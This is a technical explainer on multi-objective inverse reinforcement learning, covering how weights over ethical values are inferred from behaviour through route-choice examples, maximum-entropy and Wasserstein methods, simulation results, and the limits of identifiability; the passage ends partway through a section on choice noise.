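# Recovering Weights over Ethical Values with Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning

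## Values as separate rewards and the inverse problem

Multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate, from a person's behaviour, how much that person cares about each of several values, such as safety or fairness. They start with a list of values and a separate scoring function for each. They treat the person as if they added up the scores, each multiplied by a weight for its importance, and search for the weights that best fit the behaviour. One motive is that software increasingly acts for people whose priorities differ. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that surveying those priorities takes too much labour to do on a large scale. The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical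 reward as it can.

### States, policies and reward vectors

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in it. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each one. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. In the road network that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulate, each stretch of road is a state, the choice of the next stretch at a junction is an action, and a complete trip is a trajectory. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the best policy has the largest expected sum of rewards.

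A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from an ordinary one only in that its reward is a list of numbers, called the reward vector, instead of a single number. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this list as having one entry for each of two or more objectives. When the objectives are ethical values, each entry is a value reward, a score for how well an action in a given state serves one named value.

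Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also use a simulated fire in a high-rise building, with two values. Professionalism means following good firefighting practice, and proximity means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. Evacuating the occupants scores high on proximity but can score badly on professionalism if the fire is fierce and the firefighter knows little about the building, because it puts the firefighter's life at risk. Combining the values into a single reward would mean deciding how to resolve that conflict before anyone had examined it. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point with a robot that smashes a vase. With one reward, the robot can explain only that swerving would have lowered its expected reward by, say, 3.451. With separate rewards, it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5%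 more likely, and the robot's owner could then disagree with the estimate or with the robot's priorities.

Value rewards add up over time. The value total for value $i$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $R_i$ is the value reward, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the expectation averages over everything chance might do. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave it out and add up the rewards over a limited number of steps.

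### Two routes and a weighted sum

In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a driver can choose between two routes to the same place. Route 1 is a short trip through a congested city centre, and route 2 is a slightly slower trip by highway that burns much less fuel. Two values matter, efficiency (time lost, as a negative number) and sustainability (fuel burned, also negative). Route 1 totals −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while route 2 totals −2.1 and −1.2.

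Neither route is better on both counts, so the totals alone do not say which to take. Linear scalarization settles it by multiplying each total by a weight and adding the results. Suppose that the driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, which gives weights of (2, 1):

- Route 1: 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6
- Route 2: 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4

Route 2 has the higher weighted sum, although efficiency has twice the weight and route 1 is more efficient. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain on the less important value makes up for a small loss on the more important one. A driver who ranked the values strictly, and considered sustainability only to break ties on efficiency, would take route 1.

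The choice of route depends only on the ratio between the weights. Weights of (2/3, 1/3) rank the routes exactly as (2, 1) does, so researchers usually make the weights sum to one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the size of a weight also depends on the units of its value reward. If every efficiency score were doubled, equal weights would describe the same driver. Calling efficiency "twice as important" as sustainability is therefore meaningful only when the units of both are known.

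The weighted sum is also technically convenient. Weighting the totals at the end of a trip gives the same result as weighting the value rewards at each step and then adding them up. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that this turns the multi-objective problem into an ordinary one with a single reward, so the ordinary algorithms apply.

### Which policies weights can pick out

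A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another. Both routes qualify. A hypothetical route 3, scoring −2.0 on efficiency and −1.7 on sustainability, would also be Pareto-optimal. It is slower than route 1 and burns more fuel than route 2, but neither route beats it on both values. Yet no weights make it the best choice. Route 1 outscores it whenever efficiency weighs more than 1.5 times as much as sustainability, and route 2 outscores it whenever efficiency weighs less than 5 times as much, so at least one of them always outscores it.

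The convex coverage set consists of the Pareto-optimal policies that are best for at least one choice of weights, here routes 1 and 2. It leaves out policies like route 3. Hayes and colleagues call the set of all policies that are best for some weights the convex hull, and use "convex coverage set" for any part of it that still contains a best policy for every choice of weights. The two differ when policies can involve chance. If efficiency weighs exactly 8/3 times as much as sustainability, routes 1 and 2 tie, and so does every policy that chooses between them at random, whatever the probabilities. The hull then contains infinitely many policies, but routes 1 and 2 are enough for coverage.

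A driver who tosses a fair coin every morning to choose between routes 1 and 2 averages −1.95 on efficiency and −1.6 on sustainability, which is better than route 3 on both. If only averages matter and chance is acceptable, route 3 is no longer Pareto-optimal. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) accordingly concludes that in many cases it is enough to compute a convex coverage set of deterministic policies. But chance is not always acceptable. Hayes and colleagues remark, for example, that patients would probably object to a policy that picked their medicines at random.

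### Working back from choices to weights

So far the weights were given and the task was to find the best policy. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the behaviour of a demonstrator (the person or simulated agent who supplies the data) and has to find weights under which that behaviour is best, or nearly best.

If the driver takes route 2, they give up 0.3 of efficiency for 0.8 of sustainability. The observer can then infer that the driver weighs efficiency at most 8/3, or about 2.67, times as much as sustainability. The true weights of (2, 1) meet that condition, but so do equal weights. Choices between other pairs of routes would narrow the range.

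Besides the agents' choices, the observer needs a list of the relevant values and a reward for each one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that someone has already drawn up the list and that everyone under study understands the values in roughly the same way. They admit that the second assumption can fail, since people may take fairness to mean balanced give and take in one setting and an equal division of the workload in another. If two people differ in this way, they may behave differently because of what they mean by fairness rather than how much they care about it. Where nobody has written down the value rewards, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn them from judgements of how much better one trajectory serves a given value than another does. They then adjust each agent's weights until the resulting policy visits the same states and takes the same actions about as often as the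 demonstrator does.

### Origins in single-reward methods

The inverse problem predates the interest in values. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to recover one reward function from behaviour they assumed was optimal. They thought it could be used to teach a machine a skill by example or to find out what reward a natural system is maximizing. Two features of their work carried over into the multi-objective version. For large problems, they approximated the reward as a weighted sum of simpler functions. They also found that a large set of reward functions fits any observed policy, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal.

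*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) made the weighted sum central to its method. Its example was a highway driver who trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could write down the right weights. They therefore assumed a reward of the form $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of known features of the state and $w$ is a list of unknown weights. The expected reward of a policy is then the weights times the expected feature totals, and the algebra is the same as for value totals. One of them drove in their simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. For the careful style, the algorithm produced a weight of −0.077 on collisions and its largest positive weight on the right-hand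 lane, which this driver preferred. For the style of hitting as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was +0.234.

Abbeel and Ng did not present these weights as the driver's priorities, though they look like them. They proved that the learned policy performs about as well as the demonstrator, measured by the demonstrator's own unknown reward. They said that the algorithm need not recover that reward and that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. This hardly matters for an apprentice driver. The multi-objective version keeps the mathematics, but its features are named values and its weights are a person's priorities. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), a framework for fitting a robot's behaviour to its user, is typical of this reading. It represents the user's preference as a weight vector and infers the user's "inherent values and priorities" from a demonstration. When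 the weights are the finding, a method that produces a good policy from the wrong weights has failed, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee no longer covers what the user of the method wants to know. The signs of the weights also change. Abbeel and Ng needed negative weights because some of their features, such as collisions, were bad. With named values, a higher score always means that the action serves the value better, so the weights can all be zero or more.

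### Three things that papers call "weights"

Papers in this area use one word for three different quantities, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

The weights in the route example apply to values. Each component of the reward vector corresponds to a value, and the weights describe how much each value matters to one person.

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations from several people by learning one reward function from each expert's demonstrations and then a set of weights over those functions. A weight of 0.7 on the first expert indicates how far the agent should follow that expert, not how much the expert cares about safety, since each reward function already blends everything that guided the expert's behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish between having one objective per value and having one per stakeholder. They also describe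 a way to combine the two, in which each stakeholder has a personal trade-off between shared values and a further function balances the stakeholders against each other.

The remaining sense is a single weight between ethics and task. Peschl and colleagues use one in a simulated emergency, where an agent earns its task reward by standing at a fire extinguisher while six lost people need an escort. They combine the two sides as $\lambda r_P + (1 - \lambda) f_\theta$, where $r_P$ is the task reward, $f_\theta$ is a reward for helping people that they learned from simulated demonstrations, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. They varied $\lambda$ by hand to map out the possible compromises for comparison with their own method. Noothigattu and colleagues use the same split in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018). According to *Metanormative Theory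 for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), they train one policy on a reward learned from demonstrations of the desired behaviour and another that maximizes the task reward. A single weight of this kind shows how much ethics as a whole counts against the task, but it cannot separate one ethical value from another, such as honesty from safety.

### What the model assumes about people

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues state three assumptions that let them pass from trajectories to weights over values.

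The method assumes that how well a trajectory serves a value is the sum of that value's rewards at each step. This is clearly right for fuel, since the fuel burned on a trip is the total burned on its segments. Other values, such as keeping promises, fit less easily. Whether an action keeps a promise depends on what someone promised earlier, so a step-by-step score can capture it only if the current state's description includes a record of the promise.

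Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues next assume that a person ranks trajectories according to a weighted sum of the value totals, with no negative weights. A person in the model can be indifferent to a value, which then has a weight of zero, but cannot prefer to act against it. They call this assumption strict because it limits the kinds of priorities a person can have. The mathematics doesn't establish whether people actually trade values at constant rates, which is a question about psychology.

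Finally, they assume that an artificial agent should be able to reproduce a person's decisions by choosing according to value totals and weights, with other considerations only breaking ties. The paper cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that quick intuition drives most moral judgement, and it offers the model only as a hypothesis about the outcomes of deliberation, not the thinking behind them. They had not yet tested this hypothesis outside simulation. If it is wrong, the recovered weights can misrepresent a person's values. For example, if a driver takes route 2 because it passes a favourite bakery, a fit to that driver's trips will attribute the choice to sustainability, because nothing in the reward vector represents bakeries.

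## Computing weights from demonstrated behaviour

Once an observer has a value reward for every value, only the weights remain to be found. The observer finds them by comparing the value totals of what the demonstrator did with those of what the demonstrator could have done instead. The simplest approach assumes that every choice is optimal under the demonstrator's weights. Other methods allow for mistakes, and how they do so can greatly change the weights they recover.

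### Ruling out weights one choice at a time

The driver in the two-route example takes route 2. If they always pick the option that scores best by their own weights, they weigh efficiency at most 8/3 times as much as sustainability. With a weight of $w$ on efficiency and $1 - w$ on sustainability, this means $w \le 8/11$, or about 0.73. Suppose the same driver takes a faster road on another trip, which gains 0.4 of efficiency and loses 0.5 of sustainability. Then $0.4w \ge 0.5(1-w)$, so $w$ is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Together, the two trips narrow $w$ to between 0.56 and 0.73, a range that contains the driver's true weight of 2/3.

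The same reasoning works for any number of values. If $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $V(\pi)$ is the list of value totals for a policy $\pi$, then

$$w \cdot \left(V(\pi_E) - V(\pi)\right) \ge 0$$

for every policy $\pi$ that the demonstrator could have followed instead. Each rejected policy therefore supplies one inequality, which can rule out part of the space of possible weights. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses a strict version of this inequality for a person's stated preference between two policies.

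With two values, a boundary such as 8/11 is a corner weight, the term Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) use in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* for a point where the best policy changes. They also describe an older algorithm for inferring weights, convex hull value iteration. It learns how much each action is worth on every objective, turns each observed action into constraints on the weights, and keeps the weights that satisfy them all.

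Larger tasks have too many inequalities to write out. A problem with 1,200 states and 7 actions, for example, has $7^{1200}$ deterministic policies. Practical methods therefore start with a guess at the weights, compute how someone with those weights would behave, and improve the guess based on how that behaviour differs from the demonstrator's.

Inconsistent behaviour causes a worse problem because it can rule out all possible weights. Suppose another driver takes route 2 on 60% of trips and route 1 on the other 40%. The route 2 trips require an efficiency weight of at most 8/11 and the route 1 trips require at least 8/11, so the weight must be exactly 8/11. If this driver is also inconsistent about taking the faster road, those trips require a weight of exactly 5/9, so no weights satisfy every inequality.

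### Matching value totals

An observer can match a driver's average results more easily than each individual choice. The driver who takes route 2 on 60% of trips averages −1.98 on efficiency and −1.52 on sustainability, and the observer can look for a policy with the same averages. Abbeel and Ng used this method to train an agent to drive.

However, matching the driver's averages does not reveal the weights. A policy that picks route 2 with probability 0.6 reproduces those averages exactly, and the observer can write it down without considering weights. To infer the weights, the observer needs an assumption about how often a person with given weights would take each route.

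### The maximum-entropy model and its gradient

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, supplies such an assumption. It gives a trajectory $\tau$ with value totals $V(\tau)$ the probability

$$P_w(\tau) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot V(\tau))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(w \cdot V(\tau')).$$

Trajectories with equal weighted sums are equally likely, and a trajectory whose weighted sum is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Poor choices remain possible but become rarer the worse they score. The name comes from the fact that, of all probability distributions over trajectories with the same average value totals, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds as little further structure as possible. The formula applies directly when each action has only one possible result, as on the road network. Tasks that involve chance need a step-by-step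 version.

The observer now looks for the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable. If $\bar V_E$ is the demonstrator's average list of value totals, the average log-probability of the recorded trajectories is

$$L(w) = w \cdot \bar V_E - \log Z(w).$$

To improve a guess, the observer needs the slope of $L$ with respect to each weight. The first term contributes $\bar V_{E,i}$, the demonstrator's average total on value $i$. For the second term, differentiating $\log Z$ gives

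$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{Z(w)} \sum_\tau V_i(\tau)\exp(w \cdot V(\tau)) = \sum_\tau P_w(\tau)\,V_i(\tau),$$

which is the average total that the model predicts for value $i$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \bar V_{E,i} - \mathbb{E}_w[V_i].$$

The gradient is thus the demonstrator's value totals minus the model's. If the demonstrator achieves more safety than the model predicts, the safety weight should rise. When the totals match for every value, the gradient is zero and the search stops, so the best fit again requires matching value totals.

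Kitaoka and Eto (2023), in *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization*, point out that the maximum-entropy objective is convex when written as a loss to minimize, so the search cannot get stuck at weights that are only locally best. They conclude that gradient descent converges if the set of trajectories is finite and a best set of weights exists. Keeping the weights within fixed bounds guarantees that a best set exists.

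One step by hand shows the update at work. Take the driver who chooses route 2 on 60% of trips and start from weights of (0.5, 0.5). Route 1 then scores −1.90 and route 2 scores −1.65. The lead of 0.25 gives route 2 a predicted probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.25})$, or about 56%. The totals compare as follows:

| | Driver's average | Model's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −1.980 | −1.969 | −0.011 |
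| Sustainability | −1.520 | −1.550 | +0.030 |

The driver does better on sustainability than the model predicts and slightly worse on efficiency. Adding these differences to the weights gives (0.489, 0.530), which rescales to about 0.48 for efficiency and 0.52 for sustainability so that the weights sum to one. With the new weights, the model predicts route 2 on just under 57% of trips, so the next step shifts the weights in the same direction. The process settles at about (0.36, 0.64), where the prediction reaches 60%.

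Under the strict inequalities, the same driver had an efficiency weight of 8/11, or about 0.73, because the observer treated the mixture of routes as exact indifference. Here the observer treats it as a noisy preference for route 2, and assumes a particular amount of noise by making the weights sum to one.

### The weight-learning algorithm, line by line

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues turn this gradient into an algorithm for tasks with many states. They adapt deep maximum-entropy IRL, a 2015 method by Wulfmeier and colleagues in which a neural network represents the reward. For this task the network shrinks to a single layer with one number per value, and those numbers are the weights. The procedure runs as follows:

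1. Start with a weight for each value, somewhere between 0 and 1.
2. Count how often the demonstrator takes each action $a$ in each state $s$. Call this count $\mu(s,a)$.
3. Use the current weights to combine the value rewards into one reward, $R_w(s,a) = w \cdot R(s,a)$.
4. Compute the policy of a noisy agent with that reward, by soft value iteration.
5. Calculate how often this policy would take each action in each state within the time limit. Call this $\hat\mu(s,a)$.
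6. Change the weights by $-\lambda \sum_{s,a} (\hat\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,a))\,R(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the step, and return to step 3.

Step 4 takes most of the explaining. Ordinary value iteration works backwards from the end of the task and gives each state the value of its best action. The soft version gives the other actions some influence too:

$$Q(s,a) = R_w(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,U(s'), \qquad U(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

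Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, $Q$ is the worth of an action including what follows it, and $U$ is the worth of a state. The policy takes action $a$ with probability $\exp(Q(s,a) - U(s))$. At a junction between routes 1 and 2, with equal weights, $U$ is $\log(e^{-1.90} + e^{-1.65})$, or about −1.07. Route 2 gets a probability of $\exp(-1.65 + 1.07)$, the same 56% as before. Because the calculation works state by state, the computer never has to list whole trajectories.

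Step 5 instead runs forward in time. It starts from the probabilities of the initial states, applies the policy and the transition function to find where the agent is likely to be one step later, and repeats this up to the time limit while adding up the visits. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues count visits to state-action pairs, rather than only to states as Wulfmeier and colleagues did, because their value rewards also depend on the action.

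The sum in step 6 is another form of the maximum-entropy gradient. A value total is the number of visits to each state-action pair times the pair's value reward, summed over all pairs. The sum in step 6 is therefore the model's totals minus the demonstrator's, and subtracting it moves the weights in the same direction as the hand calculation.

The published procedure has no step that keeps the weights non-negative or makes them sum to one, which can affect the answer. In the route example, small steps from (0.5, 0.5) without rescaling would end near (0.44, 0.67). These weights also predict route 2 on 60% of trips, but they are in a different ratio.

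### Learning the value rewards beforehand

The algorithm needs value rewards as input, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn them separately for each value from graded comparisons of two trajectories. Each grade is a number between 0 and 1 for how much better the first trajectory serves the value. If the first trajectory's value total exceeds the second's by $d$, the grade is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. For example, route 2 beats route 1 on sustainability by 0.8, so its grade is 0.69. Saying only that route 2 is greener would not give the size of the difference, which matters because the weights multiply it. The researchers train a neural network to reproduce the grades. They prove that if it does so perfectly and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned totals differ from the true ones only by a constant, which cancels in any comparison of two trajectories. In their experiments,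 they calculated the grades from the true value rewards. For human judges, they suggest ratings on a numerical scale as an approximation. The scale would then set the units of the value reward and therefore affect the size of its weight.

### Recovering weights in the Firefighters simulation

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the whole procedure on the simulated high-rise fire, where the values are professionalism and proximity. The simulation has 1,200 states, which describe factors such as fire intensity, the number of occupants and the firefighter's health. Its 7 actions include evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. Containing an active fire earns 0.8 on professionalism and 0.2 on proximity. Gathering information about an unfamiliar building earns 1.0 on professionalism but −0.5 on proximity, because it delays the rescue. Each simulated firefighter acts for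 50 steps.

For each value, the researchers first learned a reward from 10,000 graded pairs of trajectories. They checked these rewards on 1,000 random pairs by combining them under each of six weight settings. The learned rewards gave the same ranking as the true ones in 98.7% to 99.5% of cases. For each setting, they then created an agent, ran the weight-learning algorithm 10 times, and averaged the results. The table lists the professionalism weight first in each pair of weights, and its value totals are those of the original agents.

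| True weights | Recovered weights | Professionalism total | Proximity total | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.0, 1.0) | (0.001, 1.000) | 4.25 | 3.50 | 99.2% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.201, 0.800) | 4.38 | 3.40 | 99.5% |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.401, 0.601) | 4.53 | 3.28 | 99.3% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.601, 0.401) | 4.64 | 3.15 | 99.6% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.800, 0.201) | 4.79 | 3.06 | 99.4% |
| (1.0, 0.0) | (1.000, 0.002) | 4.91 | 2.92 | 99.4% |

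Every recovered weight is within 0.002 of the true weight. With the true value rewards instead of the learned ones, the recovered weights are correct to three decimal places. Preference accuracy is the share of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories that the recovered weights and learned rewards rank the same way as the original agent would, counting near-ties as ties. It shows that the results also hold for poor trajectories that the agents would rarely produce.

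Two features of the experiment made the task easier than it would be with people. The researchers had built the agents, so they calculated the visit counts in step 2 from each agent's exact policy instead of from recorded demonstrations, which amounts to having unlimited data. The agents' policies also came from the same soft value iteration that the algorithm uses in step 4, so its model of choice noise was exactly right, which would not be guaranteed for human behaviour. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover weights from behaviour generated by its own model, even with small errors in the value rewards.

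The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much error finite data would add to the recovered weights. The gradient depends on the demonstrator's behaviour only through its value totals. Between the settings (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), the professionalism total changes by only 0.11 and the proximity total by 0.13. When the researchers sampled 1,000 trajectories from a policy, the averages for these two settings had a spread of roughly 0.03 to 0.05. An observer with 1,000 recorded trajectories might therefore miss the true weights by several hundredths, which is still useful but much less precise than 0.002. The same researchers' road-network simulation had a different problem, because the algorithm reproduced the routes perfectly but sometimes returned the wrong weights.

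### Training one policy for all weights

The algorithm solves the task again after every change to the weights. A computer can do this quickly when the task has 1,200 states, but not when the states are a robot's camera images. Some researchers therefore train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so that changing the weights changes the behaviour without further training.

*Promptable Behaviors* applies this idea to a robot that searches simulated houses for objects. During training, every episode uses a new random set of weights over five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and safety. The researchers then freeze the policy. Given a demonstration with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, they look for the weights that minimize

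$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; w),$$

or in other words the weights under which the frozen policy would have been most likely to take the demonstrated actions. They run gradient descent from several starting points and average the results. Only five numbers can change, so the search is fast.

The researchers tested this on demonstrations from people in five scenarios, each of which gave priority to one or two objectives. They compared the inferred weights with weights set by human experts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights have the same proportions. One demonstration gave a similarity of 0.707. This is a modest result, because equal weights on all five objectives would score 0.63 against an expert who split the weight evenly between two of them. The weights inferred from demonstrations were also closer to equal than those from any other method in the study. When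 human judges chose which of two trajectories better suited a scenario, they picked the one based on the inferred weights 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that several similar sets of weights can lead to the same trajectory. Asking people to compare groups of trajectories worked considerably better, with a similarity of up to 0.935.

Lu and colleagues also begin with an agent that can act on any weights, but they treat inference as a prediction task. Their method, dynamic weight-based preference inference, runs the agent with many different weights, records the reward totals each time, and trains a neural network to predict the weights from the totals. The network can then infer the weights behind a new demonstration in one pass, with no further search. To prepare it for imperfect demonstrators, they made half of the training demonstrations suboptimal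 by having the agent sometimes choose its second- or third-best action.

Lu and colleagues tested the method in three small grid worlds. In the first, a submarine trades time against treasure. In the second, an agent collects items near a busy road and has five objectives, including speed, obeying the traffic rules and avoiding collisions. The third has an altruism objective, which rewards the agent when another agent collects the red items that the other agent wants. For comparison, they reimplemented two earlier methods that train an agent for each new guess at the weights. The projection method guesses at random, while multiplicative weights apprenticeship learning (MWAL) adjusts each weight according to the gap between the agent's and the demonstrator's totals for that objective.

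In the submarine task, the new method put every set of weights in the correct region between corner weights. Its accuracy was 20% higher than the projection method's and 42% higher than MWAL's. In the traffic task, its error was 95% lower than the projection method's and 98% lower than MWAL's. In the item-gathering task, its error was about 75% lower than either method's. Including training time, it was 50% to 95% faster than the alternatives.

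These scores mostly measure behaviour, so they are weak evidence that the inferred weights describe the demonstrator's priorities. Lu and colleagues count an answer as correct if it leads to an equivalent policy, and in the traffic and item-gathering tasks the error is the squared difference between the reward totals that the inferred and the true weights produce. A network trained to minimize squared error also tends to output the average of all the training weights that fit a demonstration. For a driver who always takes route 2, that average would be near the middle of the range from 0 to 8/11, and choosing different training weights would shift it. The test demonstrations contained the same proportion of suboptimal behaviour as the training demonstrations, so the results do not show how the method copes with other kinds of mistakes.

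### Methods that assume the best choice every time

MWAL did badly on imperfect demonstrations, and the route example suggests why. Like the maximum-entropy method, it compares the demonstrator's totals with a model's totals and shifts weight towards values on which the demonstrator does better. But its model always takes the best option. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the model takes route 2 on every trip and totals −2.1 on efficiency and −1.2 on sustainability. The driver who takes route 2 on 60% of trips averages −1.98 and −1.52, which is better on efficiency and worse on sustainability. MWAL therefore keeps raising the efficiency weight towards 8/11, where the two routes tie, whereas the maximum-entropy method lowered it from the same starting point and data.

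Wasserstein IRL shares this assumption. It takes its name from a measure of the distance between the learner's trajectories and the demonstrator's, and it suits large planning problems such as staff scheduling, where a manager might balance holiday requests, an even workload and training. The maximum-entropy formula requires a sum over all possible trajectories, which is expensive when the options are every possible schedule. Wasserstein IRL needs only the best schedule for the current weights, which standard optimization software can find. It then minimizes

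$$F(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ w \cdot V(\text{best option under } w) - w \cdot V(\text{option chosen}) \right],$$

the average amount by which the demonstrator's $N$ choices fall short of the best available ones, as judged by the current weights.

Kitaoka and Eto proved that this search converges. They showed that $F$ is convex and that the average difference between the best option's totals and the chosen option's totals, across the choices, is a valid direction for the update. After each update, a projection returns the weights to the permitted set. If the steps shrink towards zero but still add up to infinity, the search gets arbitrarily close to the minimum in a finite number of steps. With fixed-size steps, they could guarantee only that it comes within a certain distance of the minimum. They also explained why the weights should sum to one. Doubling all the weights doubles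 $F$ without changing any decision, so if their sum were not fixed, the search could reduce $F$ just by shrinking every weight towards zero.

The convergence proof left open whether the learner ends up behaving like the demonstrator. Kitaoka and Eto (2023), in *A proof of imitation of Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization*, answered this question for demonstrators whose choices are the best under some set of weights. When $F$ is close to zero, the learner's and demonstrator's decisions score almost equally well under the learned weights. If the learner and demonstrator also break ties by the same fixed rule, and the average difference in totals reaches zero, their decisions are identical.

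Neither proof shows that the learned weights equal the demonstrator's. For example, if a driver always takes route 2, a learner that starts from (0.5, 0.5) already makes the same choice, so $F$ is zero from the start and the weights never change, whether the driver's own efficiency weight is 0.1 or 0.7.

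## Why different weights can explain the same behaviour

Weights are identifiable when only one set of them fits the behaviour an observer could record. Often more than one set fits, as with the driver who always takes route 2, and a longer record of the same choices usually doesn't rule out the others.

### What consistent and inconsistent drivers reveal

Ties between policies, such as the one at 8/11 in the route example, divide the possible weights into regions. A consistent driver's choices show which region contains their weights, but not where in it they lie. With three values, the possible weights form a triangle, and the ties cut it into polygons. More alternatives, such as the faster road, mean more ties and smaller regions. But with a finite number of alternatives, some regions will still contain more than one set of weights.

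A driver's occasional mistakes reveal more about their weights than perfect choices would. Under the maximum-entropy model, a driver with an efficiency weight of 0.1 takes route 2 on 67% of trips, while a driver with a weight of 0.7 takes it on only 51%, because the routes are nearly tied for the second driver. A hundred trips from each would almost always be enough to tell them apart. It would take thousands of trips to distinguish drivers with weights of 0.6 and 0.7, who take route 2 on 53% and 51% of trips.

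The same holds when people compare two trajectories instead of demonstrating one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a judge whose errors follow the maximum-entropy pattern reveals more about the reward than a judge who never errs. A perfect judge only ranks the trajectories, while a noisy judge reverses close calls more often than clear ones, so the frequency of reversals measures how far apart two trajectories are in reward. They stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of the differences.

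### Values that rise and fall together

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' road-network simulation, Roadworld, shows how large a region can be in practice. It uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments, and three values: efficiency, sustainability and comfort, which is lower on faster roads. Each simulated agent always takes the route that scores best by its own weights. The weight-learning algorithm learned to choose the same routes as every agent, apart from ties, but several of the weights it recovered were wrong. The table shows six of the ten agents, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The recovered weights are averages of ten runs.

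| True weights | Recovered weights | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.941, 0.004, 0.055) | 99.0% |

The first agent does not care about fuel at all, but its recovered weights include a moderate weight on fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between saving time and saving fuel. Cars burn less fuel on faster roads, so the segments that save time also tend to save fuel, and a weight on one value can replace a weight on the other. The errors fit this explanation. Across all ten agents, the comfort weight is never off by more than 0.075, while the efficiency weight is off by as much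 as 0.223, and most of the weight missing from one of the two correlated values is added to the other.

If fuel were always exactly $c$ times travel time, the two terms would merge:

$$w_{\text{su}} R_{\text{su}} + w_{\text{ef}} R_{\text{ef}} = (c\,w_{\text{su}} + w_{\text{ef}})\,R_{\text{ef}}.$$

Behaviour would then depend only on the sum in brackets, so it would be impossible to tell from behaviour how that sum divides between the two values. In Roadworld the correlation is imperfect, so the split affects some choices, but few of the best routes depend on it. The agent with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67) averages −6.798 on sustainability, −8.991 on comfort and −4.819 on efficiency. The agent that weighs all three values equally averages −6.796, −8.993 and −4.819. The two agents drive in practically the same way, although the first gives fuel use no weight and the second gives it as much weight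 as each of the other values.

This also casts doubt on the result in the table that looks most accurate, the one for equal weights. The search stops once the routes match, so it can stop anywhere in the region of weights that produce those routes, depending on where it started. The average of ten runs will tend to fall well inside that region. That probably explains why the method recovered equal weights, which lie in the middle of the triangle, almost exactly, but returned a positive number in place of zero for weights on the triangle's edge.

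### Choice noise mistaken for priorities

Frequencies reveal the strength of a preference only if the observer knows how noisy the demonstrator is. The maximum-entropy formula can include a sharpness $\beta$, which multiplies the weighted sum before the exponential:

$$P_w(\tau) \propto \exp(\beta\, w \cdot V(\tau)).$$

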